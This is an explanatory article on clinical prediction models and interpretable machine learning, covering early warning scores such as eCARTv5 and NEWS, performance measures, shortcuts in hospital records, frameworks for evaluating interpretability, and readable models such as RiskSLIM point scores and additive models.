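# Explaining AI decisions to clinicians, and using interpretable models to audit and correct them

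## Clinical prediction models and the people who must understand them

A clinical prediction model is a calculation that uses facts about a patient to estimate the probability of a medical event, for example that the patient has a disease now or will need intensive care by tomorrow. Some models are simple enough for a nurse to calculate on paper. Hospitals run many others automatically inside the electronic health record, and the newer ones rely on machine learning, in which an algorithm works out the calculation from past cases instead of an expert writing it down. The clinician who receives the output remains responsible for acting on it, even when nobody on the ward can explain how the computer produced it. Researchers in interpretable and explainable AI study how people can understand what a model computes, and whether that understanding helps them use the model well, find its faults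 or repair them.

### From past records to a risk score

*Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical modern clinical prediction model, an early warning score for adults on ordinary hospital wards. eCARTv5 predicts death on the ward or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. It uses 97 inputs, which modellers call features, including age, vital signs, laboratory values, nurses' entries such as how much oxygen the patient is getting, recent trends and the time of day.

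The developers built the model from a training set of 901,491 past admissions to seven Illinois hospitals, all with known outcomes. They divided each stay into eight-hour blocks and had an algorithm fit gradient-boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees. Each tree consists of a few yes-or-no questions about the features, and each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. A clinician sees only a score from 0 to 100, which the software recalculates whenever new data arrive. The developers treat 93 as the threshold for moderate risk and 97 for high risk.

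A model can fit the quirks of its training records and then fail elsewhere, so developers judge it on a separate test set. Churpek and colleagues used 1,769,461 admissions to 21 hospitals in Florida, Wisconsin, Connecticut and Rhode Island, and then followed another 205,946 admissions as they happened. The US Food and Drug Administration cleared the score partly on these results. (AgileMD, the company behind the clearance, appears among the authors' affiliations.)

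### The numbers that describe a model

In the test hospitals, eCARTv5 had an AUC of 0.834. This means that about 83% of the time, it gave a higher score to a randomly chosen moment in the day before a patient deteriorated than to a randomly chosen moment that wasn't followed by deterioration within a day. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its AUC in their data was 0.91. Dividing every predicted risk by 100 would give a woman with almost certain cancer a figure below 1%, but the AUC would still be 0.91 because the order of the patients would not change.

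To act on a predicted risk, someone has to choose a threshold. Surgeons often use 10% for ADNEX. Of 894 women in the test data, 434 had a malignant tumour, and the model put 414 of them above the threshold, giving it a sensitivity (the share of real cases that it catches) of 95%. It also put 164 of the 460 women with benign tumours above the threshold (false positives). Whether 164 is too many is a medical question. A 10% threshold means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each necessary one.

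Deterioration is rare on a general ward, so even a model with a respectable-sounding AUC, such as eCARTv5, can produce many false alarms. At a score threshold of 93, eCARTv5 had a sensitivity of 51.8%, and deterioration followed only 9.0% of scores at or above that level. A nurse would see about ten false alarms for each true one.

Calibration is how closely a model's predicted risks match how often the event happens. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 patients each a risk of 20%, about 20 of them should have the event. ADNEX ranked the 894 women well, but its predicted risks were too low on average. They added up to about 353 cancers, compared with 434 actual cancers. eCARTv5 also underestimated risk at its highest scores.

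Many risk models add up their features' contributions in log odds, which are less familiar than probabilities. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a 10% risk is odds of 1 to 9, and the natural logarithm of that is about −2.2. A 50% risk is 0 on this scale, and a 90% risk is about +2.2. Adding 0.7 roughly doubles the odds at any starting risk, but it raises a 10% risk to 18% and a 50% risk to 67%, so someone who reads 0.7 as a fixed number of percentage points will misread the model.

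### Models a person can follow, and explanations for the rest

An interpretable model is one whose calculation a person can follow. (Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim defined interpretability more broadly in 2017, in terms of what a human can understand.) One example is the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which assigns points to each vital sign according to how abnormal it is. The nurse then adds up the points. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* reports that NEWS2, the successor to NEWS, is the standard score for adult patients across NHS England, but that it produces many false positives and omits age, frailty and laboratory results. A nurse can easily see these omissions and allow for them.

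eCARTv5 is an opaque model, often called a black box. Each tree is simple, but no one can hold the whole series in mind, and Churpek and colleagues put this first among their study's limitations. Secrecy has the same effect as complexity, since a formula that a company keeps to itself is closed to the nurse however short it is. Nor does opacity guarantee quality. Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024), in *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, compared six scores on 362,926 hospital stays in the Yale New Haven system. eCARTv5, which several of them had helped to develop, came first with an AUC of 0.895. But NEWS, at 0.829, beat the proprietary Epic Deterioration Index, at 0.808, which is the most widely available score of its kind.

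For an opaque model, developers can add a post hoc explanation, which is an account of the output that a separate method produces after training. *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* (Wu, Vera and colleagues, 2026) does this for a model that predicts when HIV treatment will stop controlling the virus. The model is a random forest, which combines the predictions of hundreds of decision trees, and the explanation method identifies the features that raised or lowered one patient's predicted risk. This is a local explanation because it covers one prediction for one patient, whereas a global explanation describes how the model behaves in general. For eCARTv5, the developers published a global ranking of features by importance, with the highest respiratory rate of the past 24 hours at the top. The ranking is useful, but a nurse cannot learn from it why a patient who is breathing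 normally has just scored 95.

A post hoc explanation can also be wrong about the model. Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes, and *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, 2026) shows why clinicians cannot take it for granted. The researchers gave 14 Australian intensive care doctors and nurses a correct deterioration alert with two explanations, each from a different post hoc method and each listing three main factors. For one patient, the first method put the vital sign that had set off the alarm at the top of its list, while the second method did not list it. Such methods define a "contribution" in different ways, so two lists can differ without either being a plain mistake, but nothing on the screen shows which is closer to the computation. One senior doctor preferred a list because "it fits with my ground truth",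 but that is a judgement about physiology, and a medically plausible explanation can still misdescribe what the model computed.

With NEWS the problem does not arise, because the points are the calculation.

### Why hospital records mislead

A model with a good AUC and good calibration may still have learned something dangerous, usually because of the records it was trained on. Clinicians often need to know what would have happened to patients under different care, but the records contain only what happened under the care they received.

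In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023), van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues describe a hypothetical cancer centre that uses its old records to predict six-month survival from how fast a tumour grew before treatment, and then reserves treatment for patients with a good forecast. Suppose that only fast-growing tumours respond to treatment. Patients with these tumours now go without it and die early, as the model predicted, while patients with slow-growing tumours keep receiving treatment that does nothing for them. The AUC, which is the number most people would check, remains good and so does not reveal the harm. Real records have produced the same kind of error. A pneumonia model rated patients with asthma as low risk because hospitals had treated them so intensively.

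Records also contain shortcuts, patterns that predict the outcome in the training data but are unsafe or useless to rely on in care. Hospitals draw routine blood samples in the early morning so that results are ready for the ward round. A sample taken at another hour often means that someone was worried. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* reports that the hour at which a clinician orders a test predicts death, in some cases better than the result does. The number of tests can be predictive for the same reason. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* includes among its sources of bias that sicker patients have more tests and that doctors often order tests because they suspect a problem.

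The developers of eCARTv5 faced this problem with lactate, a blood measurement that clinicians tend to order only when a patient is already getting worse. They used each lactate value for 24 hours and then treated it as missing. This keeps an old result from standing in for a current one, but the presence of a recent value still reflects a doctor's suspicion that the patient is getting worse. The 97 features also include time of day. Even the outcome is partly a human decision, since doctors arrange transfers to intensive care, and Churpek and colleagues could not separate expected transfers from unexpected ones.

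A model that relies on such patterns may do little more than turn the clinician's own worry into a number. It may also fail without warning when habits change, for instance if a hospital starts to measure lactate in every patient. A test set offers limited protection because the test hospitals probably also draw blood before the morning round, so finding a shortcut requires somebody to examine what the model uses.

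### Who needs to understand, and for what

A clinician at the bedside has little time to decide how much weight to give a model's output for one patient. The best direct evidence on what clinicians need to make that decision comes from interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands in 2024. Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, first analysed the interviews for the information people asked for. Clinicians wanted to know which patients the training data covered, so that they could judge whether their own patient belonged to that group. They wanted false positives and sensitivity reported at a threshold that matters for treatment, and found AUC alone of little help. One pointed out that a model with an AUC of 0.88 can still strike the wrong balance between missed cases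 and false alarms for the question at hand.

Later that year, Mingels, Piehl and colleagues reanalysed the same transcripts in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (2026) to examine what each group counted as understanding. The clinicians cared more about knowing how to interpret an output and act on it than about the model's inner workings. The AI experts focused on technical characteristics and performance metrics. One expert said that "the doctors know what an AUC is and the higher the better", but thought that their knowledge stops there and that most of them assume the figure holds equally for every patient.

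Some clinicians had found their own way to explore a model. For an unusually fit 80-year-old, one would enter an age of 70 and see how the prediction changed. This local explanation is crude but has perfect fidelity, because the answer comes from the model itself. But the software cannot show whether a fit 80-year-old really resembles an average 70-year-old patient.

This is weak evidence for a general rule about clinicians. Both papers rest on the same sixteen interviews, all with people in specialist centres, and only 8 of the 26 clinicians invited took part, probably the keener ones. The researchers also suspected that many of the clinicians knew too little about AI to say fully what they needed. Still, Wu and colleagues found the same wish for output that someone can act on among 16 HIV care staff in South Carolina, including pharmacists, social workers and a case manager as well as doctors.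 These staff also stressed the social circumstances that shape a patient's risk, so for them understanding a model includes knowing which factors it omits.

Someone must still be able to inspect a model's inner workings. Most of the Dutch clinicians felt unable to assess a model themselves and relied on developers, review boards and regulators to have done it. That is the job of an auditor, who may work for the hospital, a regulator or a university, and who searches the model for faults such as the shortcuts above. An auditor needs a global view of the model, and needs fidelity more than anyone else does. An explanation of eCARTv5 that left out the time of day would hide the sort of thing the auditor is looking for.

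A developer repairing a fault needs to know where in the calculation it is and what else the repair will change. In a point score, the repair can mean changing one line. In boosted trees, a single feature may affect the prediction through a great many trees. Developers also need clinicians' help with repairs because, as one of the Dutch experts admitted, someone without a clinical background finds it hard to judge which limitations are critical.

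A patient who asks "why me?" usually wants to know a cause, or something to change, and a list of features provides neither. For example, rapid breathing raises the eCARTv5 score, but a sedative that slowed the breathing could lower the score while making the patient worse. It is harder to tell from this research what patients themselves would consider a good answer, because the Dutch, Australian and South Carolina teams interviewed professionals but no patients.

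## Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition of interpretability and how to test it

A nurse, an auditor and a patient need different things from the same model, so it is often unclear what people mean when they call a model interpretable. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) proposed a definition and, more usefully, a way to test claims that rely on it. At the time, Google Scholar listed more than 20,000 publications on interpretability from the previous five years, with little agreement among them. Some researchers showed that a system was useful and inferred that people must somehow understand it. Others declared one type of model, such as a short list of rules, to be interpretable and then looked for the most accurate model of that type.

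Doshi-Velez and Kim thought both habits amounted to "you'll know it when you see it". That standard is good enough until someone has to compare two models. One model might use five features, while another compares each patient with five past cases. Both give short explanations, but counting the features or cases doesn't show which model a doctor will understand better.

In Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition, interpretability means being able to explain something, or present it, "in understandable terms to a human". This covers both a point score that a nurse can add up and an opaque model with a good post hoc explanation. The definition depends heavily on the word "explain", which they admit they have not formally defined. They propose experiments to find out which explanations work.

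### Incompleteness

Doshi-Velez and Kim say a system does not need to explain its output if its errors have no significant consequences, or if people have studied the problem so well and validated the system so thoroughly in real use that they trust it despite its imperfections. Their examples are ad servers, postcode sorting and aircraft collision avoidance, which can qualify only under the second condition. Some writers would extend that second exemption to any well-validated medical model.

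Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that when a system needs explaining, the reason is incompleteness, a gap between the problem as stated for the computer and what people want. Incompleteness differs from uncertainty, which can be measured. A radar operator may be unsure where a missile is, but can calculate how unsure and allow for it. With incompleteness, nobody knows how large the error is, and they may not know there is one.

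The early warning score eCARTv5 has both problems. The developers measured its rate of false alarms, so a hospital can plan for them. But the score may rely on signs of a doctor's worry, such as a recent lactate test, because its stated task doesn't distinguish a patient whose decline nobody has noticed from one whose doctor is already at the bedside. More data would reduce the uncertainty, but would also make the model fit the doctors' habits more closely.

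Doshi-Velez and Kim give five cases of incompleteness, including ones from science, safety and ethics. In science, a researcher wants knowledge, which nobody can write down as a quantity for an algorithm to maximise. In safety, nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail, let alone test them all. In ethics, people's idea of fairness may be too abstract to encode, and a developer who protects the obvious groups can still miss a bias that nobody anticipated.

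In a medical example of mismatched objectives, a clinical system might choose treatment to control cholesterol without considering whether the patient will keep taking it. The system could look excellent by its own measure and still recommend a drug that half the patients stop taking. A doctor who could see that it didn't consider side effects or the need to take daily tablets might notice the problem. The remaining case is a conflict between objectives, such as privacy and accurate prediction. Even if developers can define both exactly, they may not know how much of one they must give up for the other, and people may have to decide case by case.

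An explanation helps people see the effects of these gaps but does not close them. Doshi-Velez and Kim call it only one way to make those effects visible. Where researchers have turned a criterion into a formula, as they have for some kinds of fairness and privacy, they can check directly whether a system meets it.

### Three levels of evaluation

The paper mainly argues that an evaluation should match the claim it tests. A researcher who claims that an explanation helps doctors should test it with doctors, but measuring the length of the rules is enough if the claim is only that an algorithm finds shorter ones.

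Application-grounded evaluation uses real users and the real task. For example, doctors diagnose patients with and without the explanation, and researchers count correct diagnoses or errors caught. A shortened version of the task is acceptable if the participants are still experts. Doshi-Velez and Kim also want to compare the system's explanations with how much a human colleague's explanations help on the same task, which is a demanding comparison. These experiments are slow and expensive, but they test what the developer built the system to do.

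Human-grounded evaluation still uses people but simplifies the task, so researchers can recruit members of the public. It suits general questions, such as which explanations people understand best under time pressure. The easiest method is to show participants two explanations and ask which is better, though this measures little more than first impressions. In forward simulation, which is harder, participants receive an explanation and an input and have to predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and have to say what change in the input would produce a different one.

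Suppose an invented score gives two points for breathing faster than 24 times a minute and one point for being over 75, with an alert at three points. A participant told about an 80-year-old breathing 28 times a minute should predict an alert. If the researcher then asks what would cancel it, one correct answer is slower breathing, at 24 breaths a minute or below. Neither task depends on whether the patient was really getting worse, because a person who understands a model can also predict its mistakes.

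In functionally grounded evaluation, researchers measure a proxy for understanding without human subjects. The proxy is a formal property of the model, such as its number of features or the depth of a decision tree. This takes little time or money and is easy to repeat, but it assumes that earlier studies with people have shown that models with fewer features or shallower trees are easier to understand.

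Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted results at each level of evaluation to inform the others. They imagined an enormous table with a row for every real task and a column for every method. One cell might record how well a decision tree less than four levels deep helped doctors identify pneumonia in American patients under 30. An algorithm could search the table for patterns and predict which method would suit a new task. But every cell would need its own experiment, so they offered hypotheses about the patterns instead.

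Doshi-Velez and Kim expected the best explanation to depend partly on the task, including whether the user needs a global or a local explanation, which part of the problem is incomplete and how badly, how much time the user has, and what the user already knows. They also expected it to depend on the "cognitive chunks" that make up the explanation. A chunk can be a raw feature, a concept such as "neurological disorder" or an example patient. Explanations differ in how many chunks they contain and in how they organise them, for instance into rules or a hierarchy. It may also matter whether the chunks simply add up, and whether the user has to interpret probabilities. Expertise changes what counts as one chunk, since a clinician can group autism and ADHD together as developmental conditions. Experts may even prefer a somewhat larger model if it confirms what they already know.

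### One sepsis alert, two readers

Suppose a hospital uses an opaque model to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every hour it estimates each patient's risk from vital signs, blood results and doctors' orders, and it alerts the nurse if the risk passes a threshold. The developers trained it to predict a recorded diagnosis of sepsis, but the hospital wants to find patients whose sepsis nobody suspects yet.

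Suppose a model issues an alert for a woman recovering from a hip replacement, and her nurse has one minute to decide whether to call a doctor. Months later, an auditor has a week to decide whether the hospital should keep the model. The nurse's and auditor's needs differ on Doshi-Velez and Kim's factors as follows.

| Factor | Nurse, one minute | Auditor, one week |
|---|---|---|
| Global or local | Local: why this patient, and why now | Global: what drives alerts across all wards |
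| Area of incompleteness | Inputs: the model has no record that the patient has just been walking with a physiotherapist | Objective: a recorded diagnosis is a poor stand-in for early warning |
| Severity of incompleteness | One specific doubt, which the nurse can check | Open-ended, since nobody has a list of the possible faults |
| Expertise | Knows the patient and the signs of sepsis | Knows statistics, and needs clinicians to judge what is dangerous |
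| Form of chunks | Clinical signs, such as "fast heart rate" | Raw features, including orders and their timing |
| Number of chunks | About three | Hundreds |
| Structure of chunks | A list with the most important first | Groups of features that open into single features and their combinations |

A short list with heart rate at the top is useful to the nurse, who knows about the walk and can measure again in ten minutes. The auditor wants to know whether the model raises an alert only after a doctor has ordered a blood culture, the test for bacteria in the blood, and the list is little help with that. Such an alert would only repeat the doctor's own suspicion. Charts showing how the model's output changes with each feature could expose this problem, but a nurse could not read them in a minute.

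To support a claim about the nurse, researchers would give nurses realistic cases, including false alerts, and record which patients they call a doctor for. One group would see the alert alone, another would also see the explanation, and a third would get a sentence from an experienced colleague instead. Asking the nurses whether they liked the explanation would not be enough. A cheaper human-grounded study could come first, in which students predict under time pressure whether a lower heart rate would cancel the alert.

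To test whether an explanation helps auditors, researchers could train a copy of the model to rely on blood-culture orders and see whether auditors who have the explanation find the problem more often than those who don't. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a version for text classifiers that needs no auditors. Researchers insert a known shortcut, confirm that the model uses it, and check whether the explanation method ranks it near the top. A tired auditor could still miss a fault that the explanation shows.

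### Lipton's three kinds of transparency

Lipton (2016) had approached the same confusion a year earlier in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* by asking what people can understand about a model. Lipton distinguishes post hoc explanation from transparency, which means some understanding of how the model works, and divides transparency into three kinds.

A model is simulatable if a person can take its inputs and work through the whole model's calculations in a reasonable time, as a nurse does with the National Early Warning Score. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning, as a decision tree branch labelled "diastolic blood pressure over 150" does. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for example whether a mathematician can prove that it will settle on a single solution. This matters to a hospital that retrains its model every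 year, but very little to a nurse using the model.

Lipton uses these distinctions to dispute the common belief that linear models, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results, are interpretable while neural networks are not. Nobody can simulate a linear model with thousands of features. If its developers built those features through elaborate preprocessing, it is not decomposable either. A compact neural network might be easier to follow than such a model. Readable weights can also mislead, since vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. Lipton also notes that humans have none of the three kinds of transparency.

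*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by these terms, and still calls interpretability an ill-defined concept. But the terms describe properties of a model, and someone has to test whether people can make use of them. Forward simulation is a natural test of simulatability. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) reports a survey that measured simulatability with multiple-choice questions about the output of formulas, and decomposability by asking how a formula behaves as one variable moves through an interval. No standard protocol existed for measuring either property.

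### Is the concept ill defined or unnecessary?

Krishnan (2020) argues in *Against Interpretability* that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can judge whether a technical property, such as a small number of features, captures it. Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition is open to this complaint because it relies on the word "understandable", which has the same problem.

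It is also unclear what a person is supposed to understand. An account of what caused an output is different from a reason to accept it. Pedeferri's *Against Interpretability* (2021), a summary of Krishnan's paper of the same title, quotes her comparison with a person who is asked for the reason behind an answer and describes how their neurons are firing.

Krishnan also argues that interpretability is usually a means to something else, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination. She thinks people who demand interpretable models have mistaken one possible solution for the problem, and may overlook better solutions. A hospital worried about discrimination could compare the model's errors across groups of patients without explaining the model's decisions. She does not tell researchers to drop the concept of interpretability.

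Philosophers have answered the charge of vagueness by adding the missing details. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, calls a model interpretable for a particular stakeholder if that person can understand it well enough. Fleisher counts being able to use the information in an explanation as part of understanding. On this account, the sepsis model could be interpretable for its auditor but not for its nurse. Somebody still has to decide how much understanding is enough, but a hospital can do that for a given task, much as it chooses a threshold for an alert. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, instead define interpretation as turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, seem right to object that people who want to interpret a model seldom have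 a first explanation to start from.

Beisbart and Räz call Krishnan's other conclusion, that researchers should pursue the ends directly, "too quick". They suggest that interpretability may be an all-purpose means like money, which people want without knowing everything they will spend it on. Doshi-Velez and Kim's idea of incompleteness strengthens this reply. A hospital can measure discrimination directly only against groups it has thought to compare, and it can test only for failures it has imagined. Explanation serves a distinct purpose when nobody has stated the end, or listed the faults, precisely enough to measure them.

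This argument is the best answer to Krishnan. It gives a reason in principle to look inside a model, but no evidence that any particular explanation will help the person looking. Her advice still applies where a hospital can state its aim and measure it.

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, take the case against explanation further by arguing that people can trust a reliable model they don't understand if its use is ethically justified. They imagine a simple, fully transparent algorithm for allocating donor organs that is fair except that it lowers a patient's chances by a tenth for driving a red sports car. Understanding this algorithm would reduce trust in it, so understanding is not enough for trust. The example supports that conclusion, but it also shows that transparency is useful for auditing, because anyone who reads the rule will find the unfair penalty.

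Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, accept much of Krishnan's criticism but still think explanation methods can be useful. They compare these methods to a doctor's instruments. An X-ray can show a fracture and a heart monitor can show an irregular rhythm, though neither lets the doctor "understand" the patient's health. Similarly, they argue that a developer should replace a vague goal such as debugging with a specific question, such as whether a model meant to detect tennis rackets is really detecting the players, and then test whether the method answers it. The developer should also try simpler tools first.

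### What researchers have tested since 2017

Nine years after Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed their rule, most researchers have not adopted it. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in the Scopus database and counted 128 (0.7%) that had tested an explanation on people. The real share is probably much higher, because they examined only the 253 papers whose titles or abstracts contained phrases such as "user evaluation" and counted the rest as untested. They cite an earlier review of 300 papers from leading conferences, which found tests with users in one paper out of five.

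In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer a fixed set of questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these papers, 56% tested fidelity, 11% included a user study, and 11% formally defined what the explanation was meant to achieve. The researchers checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. They left out human-computer interaction conferences, where user studies are more common.

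A low rate of user studies does not by itself break the rule, because a fidelity test is the right evidence for a claim about fidelity. But 76% of the same papers demonstrated or discussed a practical benefit, and it is hard to believe that as few of those benefits depended on a person understanding something as the rate of user studies would imply.

Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners. Only 4 had run a user study, while 15 had compared explanations with expert knowledge. A false explanation can pass that comparison if it is plausible.

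Many of the studies that do involve people are weak. Of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues counted, 13 did not report how many people took part. Many recruited students in place of professionals, and many only asked participants whether they found the method explainable. Other researchers did not test their explanations on people because their model was explainable by design. Doshi-Velez and Kim do not exempt such models, and wanted explanations to be judged in the same way whether the explanation is the model itself or a post hoc account.

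Researchers have used forward simulation to test heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a neural network. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes one experiment in which the maps did not improve people's predictions of a network's answers, and another in which they helped only a little. A researcher who relied on how informative the maps look, or on a proxy that nobody had checked with people, would have missed this.

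Theorists have made more progress on what an application-grounded test should measure. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) values an explanation by how much it improves decisions, and separates three quantities. In the sepsis example, these would be how much a perfect decision-maker could gain from the information, how much of that gain nurses miss when they rely on their own judgement, and how much nurses' decisions improve when they receive the explanation. Before running a trial, researchers can check whether nurses already take account of all the information, in which case there is nothing left to gain.

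## Risk scores and additive models that can be read in full

Early warning scores such as NEWS and eCARTv5 work on tabular data, in which each row is a patient and each column is a feature with its own meaning, such as age or potassium level. With such data, a developer can train a model that people can read directly, instead of having to explain an opaque one afterwards. Some of these models fit on a card, while others have thousands of terms and are readable only in a limited sense.

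### Point scores learned from data

Panels of experts wrote some medical point scores by hand, including CHADS2, which estimates the risk of stroke. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for an earlier stroke. Other developers start with logistic regression, which learns a weight for each feature on the log-odds scale, and then round the weights to whole numbers.

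Rounding a model's weights can ruin its predictions. In *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, Ustun and Rudin (2016) rounded the weights of a model built from records of a bank's marketing calls. Every feature's weight became zero, so the score gave every customer the same 11.9% chance of opening an account. Developers often avoid this by scaling the weights so that the largest is 5 before rounding, but that can push the predictions towards 0% and 100%, which spoils calibration.

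Ustun and Rudin's own method, RiskSLIM, searches for the best whole-number score directly. The developer sets limits, such as at most five features, each worth between −5 and 5 points. RiskSLIM then looks for the score with the lowest logistic loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives a lower probability to what happened. There are too many possible scores to check one by one, so the algorithm discards whole groups once it can show that none could beat the best score found so far. If it finishes, it has proved that no other score within the limits fits the training data better. In the benchmark tests, it ran for up to 20 minutes on each dataset, and when it ran out of time, it reported how far from the best its score might be.

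The researchers worked with Massachusetts General Hospital and used RiskSLIM to build 2HELPS2B, a score that estimates the risk of a seizure in the next 24 hours for intensive care patients on continuous EEG (brain monitoring through electrodes on the scalp). The data were 5,427 recordings from 41 hospitals, and 12.5% of the recordings came from patients who went on to have a seizure. There were 87 candidate features. The score uses six items, and its name is a mnemonic for them.

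| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Any rhythmic or periodic EEG pattern faster than 2 per second | 1 |
| Epileptiform discharges (isolated spikes or sharp waves) | 1 |
| Periodic discharges or slow rhythmic waves on one side of the brain, or independent periodic discharges on both | 1 |
| Fast, rhythmic or sharp activity superimposed on such a pattern | 1 |
| Earlier seizures | 1 |
| Brief bursts of rhythmic discharges | 2 |

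| Total score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 or 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of seizure | under 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | over 95% |

Suppose a patient has had a seizure before and the EEG shows periodic discharges on the left side, once a second. That is 1 + 1 = 2 points, or a risk of 27%. If the discharges speed up to three a second, the patient gets another point and the risk rises to 50%. The risks in the second table are calculated by setting the log odds of a seizure equal to the score minus 3. If two doctors disagree about whether a sharp wave is epileptiform, they can see at once how much their disagreement changes the predicted risk.

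The score also guides how long to keep monitoring. Hsiao, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units*, give the recommended minimum as 1 hour for a score of 0, 12 hours for a score of 1 and 24 hours for anything higher. They applied the score to 670 routine recordings in Taiwan, most of them only 20 to 30 minutes long. Seizures followed 12% of the recordings that scored 1, the rate the table predicts. They also followed all five recordings that scored 4 or more, but five are too few to check the top of the scale.

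Because RiskSLIM can prove that a score is the best within its limits, doctors can find out how much a further limit reduces performance. The Massachusetts doctors later asked for a version with at most four items and several other restrictions that would make it quicker to use. The best such score had an AUC of 0.801, compared with 0.819 for the original.

A short score is also easy to reuse for another purpose. In *Association of the 2HELPS2B Score With Impaired Recovery of Consciousness*, Roosemberg, Bolaños and colleagues (2026) studied 33 patients who remained unresponsive after doctors stopped sedation. Four of the nine with a score of 2 or more showed no improvement, compared with one of the other 24. The researchers warn that 2HELPS2B was not designed to predict recovery, and that five patients without improvement are very little evidence.

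A readable formula also does not make up for a poor choice of outcome. In *An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment*, Ganjkhanloo, Springer and colleagues (2025) used records from three Johns Hopkins hospitals to reweight an 18-item score that nurses use to judge the risk of a fall. They required that no item lower the risk and that older age bands never count for less than younger ones. The AUC rose from 0.86 to 0.90 with the same items. But falls are rare, so the researchers labelled most patients by the care they had received. "High risk" mostly meant that a patient had received at least six intensive preventive measures in every three days for at least half of the stay. Of the 498 stays that included a fall, 108 were labelled "low risk". The new weights therefore largely predict which patients the nurses had already decided to protect. They are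 also no longer whole numbers (being in one's sixties now counts for 0.6 instead of 1), which makes them harder to add up at the bedside.

Another readable form is the rule list, a chain of if-then statements in which the user stops at the first one that applies. An invented example is "if the patient is confused and breathing fast, high risk; otherwise, if over 80, medium risk; otherwise, low risk". Each rule is easy to read, but its meaning depends on all the rules above it. "Over 80" here means "over 80 and not both confused and breathing fast", and in a list of thirty rules such conditions become hard to keep track of. *Interpretable Machine Learning: Fundamental Principles and 10 Grand Challenges* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) recommends rules mainly for categories that matter in complicated combinations, point scores where people need to memorise the model, and additive models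 for large sets of medical records with many continuous measurements.

### The formula of an additive model

CHADS2 treats patients aged 74 and 75 differently, but patients aged 75 and 95 alike. An additive model can follow the risk more closely because it gives each feature a curve, called a shape function, instead of a fixed number of points. Its formula is

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j)$$

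Here $x_j$ is the patient's value for feature $j$, and $f_j(x_j)$ is the height of that feature's curve at that value. The baseline $\beta_0$ is the same for everyone. $E[y]$ is the expected outcome. For a yes-or-no event such as death, this is the probability of the event, and the link function $g$ converts it to log odds. To make a prediction, the computer reads one number off each curve, adds them to the baseline, and converts the total $s$ back into a probability with $1/(1+e^{-s})$. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

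A sum of separate curves cannot show that one feature matters more at some values of another. Modellers can allow for this by adding terms for pairs of features:

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

A reader can still inspect a pair term as a grid, with one feature along each side and colour showing the contribution. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026), an engineering paper, works through an invented case with a baseline of zero. One curve contributes −0.36 and the other +0.13, which alone would give a probability of 44%. The pair term adds 0.25 and brings it to 50.5%. (The paper prints 49.5% because of a sign error in the total.) Anyone who looked only at the two curves would miss a contribution larger than the second feature's.

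### How boosted trees draw the curves

In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) trained additive models with pair terms (GA2Ms) on two hospital datasets. Like the developers of eCARTv5, they built the curves from boosted trees, but they restricted each tree to one feature or one pair of features.

At the start of training all the curves are flat, so every patient gets the same baseline risk. The algorithm compares the predictions with what happened and fits a shallow tree to the errors, using age alone. Suppose the model gives patients over 85 an average risk of 11%, but 15% of them died. The tree can split the patients at 85, and the algorithm then slightly raises the age curve for patients over 85. It recalculates the errors and moves on to the next feature. After the last feature it returns to age, and it repeats this cycle many times.

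Because each age tree depends only on age, the software can add them all into a single curve and store it as a lookup table without losing any information. This makes them readable, since the separate trees are no easier to read than any other set of trees. A model whose trees mix features can't be reduced to single-feature curves in this way.

The developers then repeat the whole procedure on many random samples of the patients and average the curves, which is called bagging. Averaging makes the curves more stable, and the spread among the repeats gives rough error bars.

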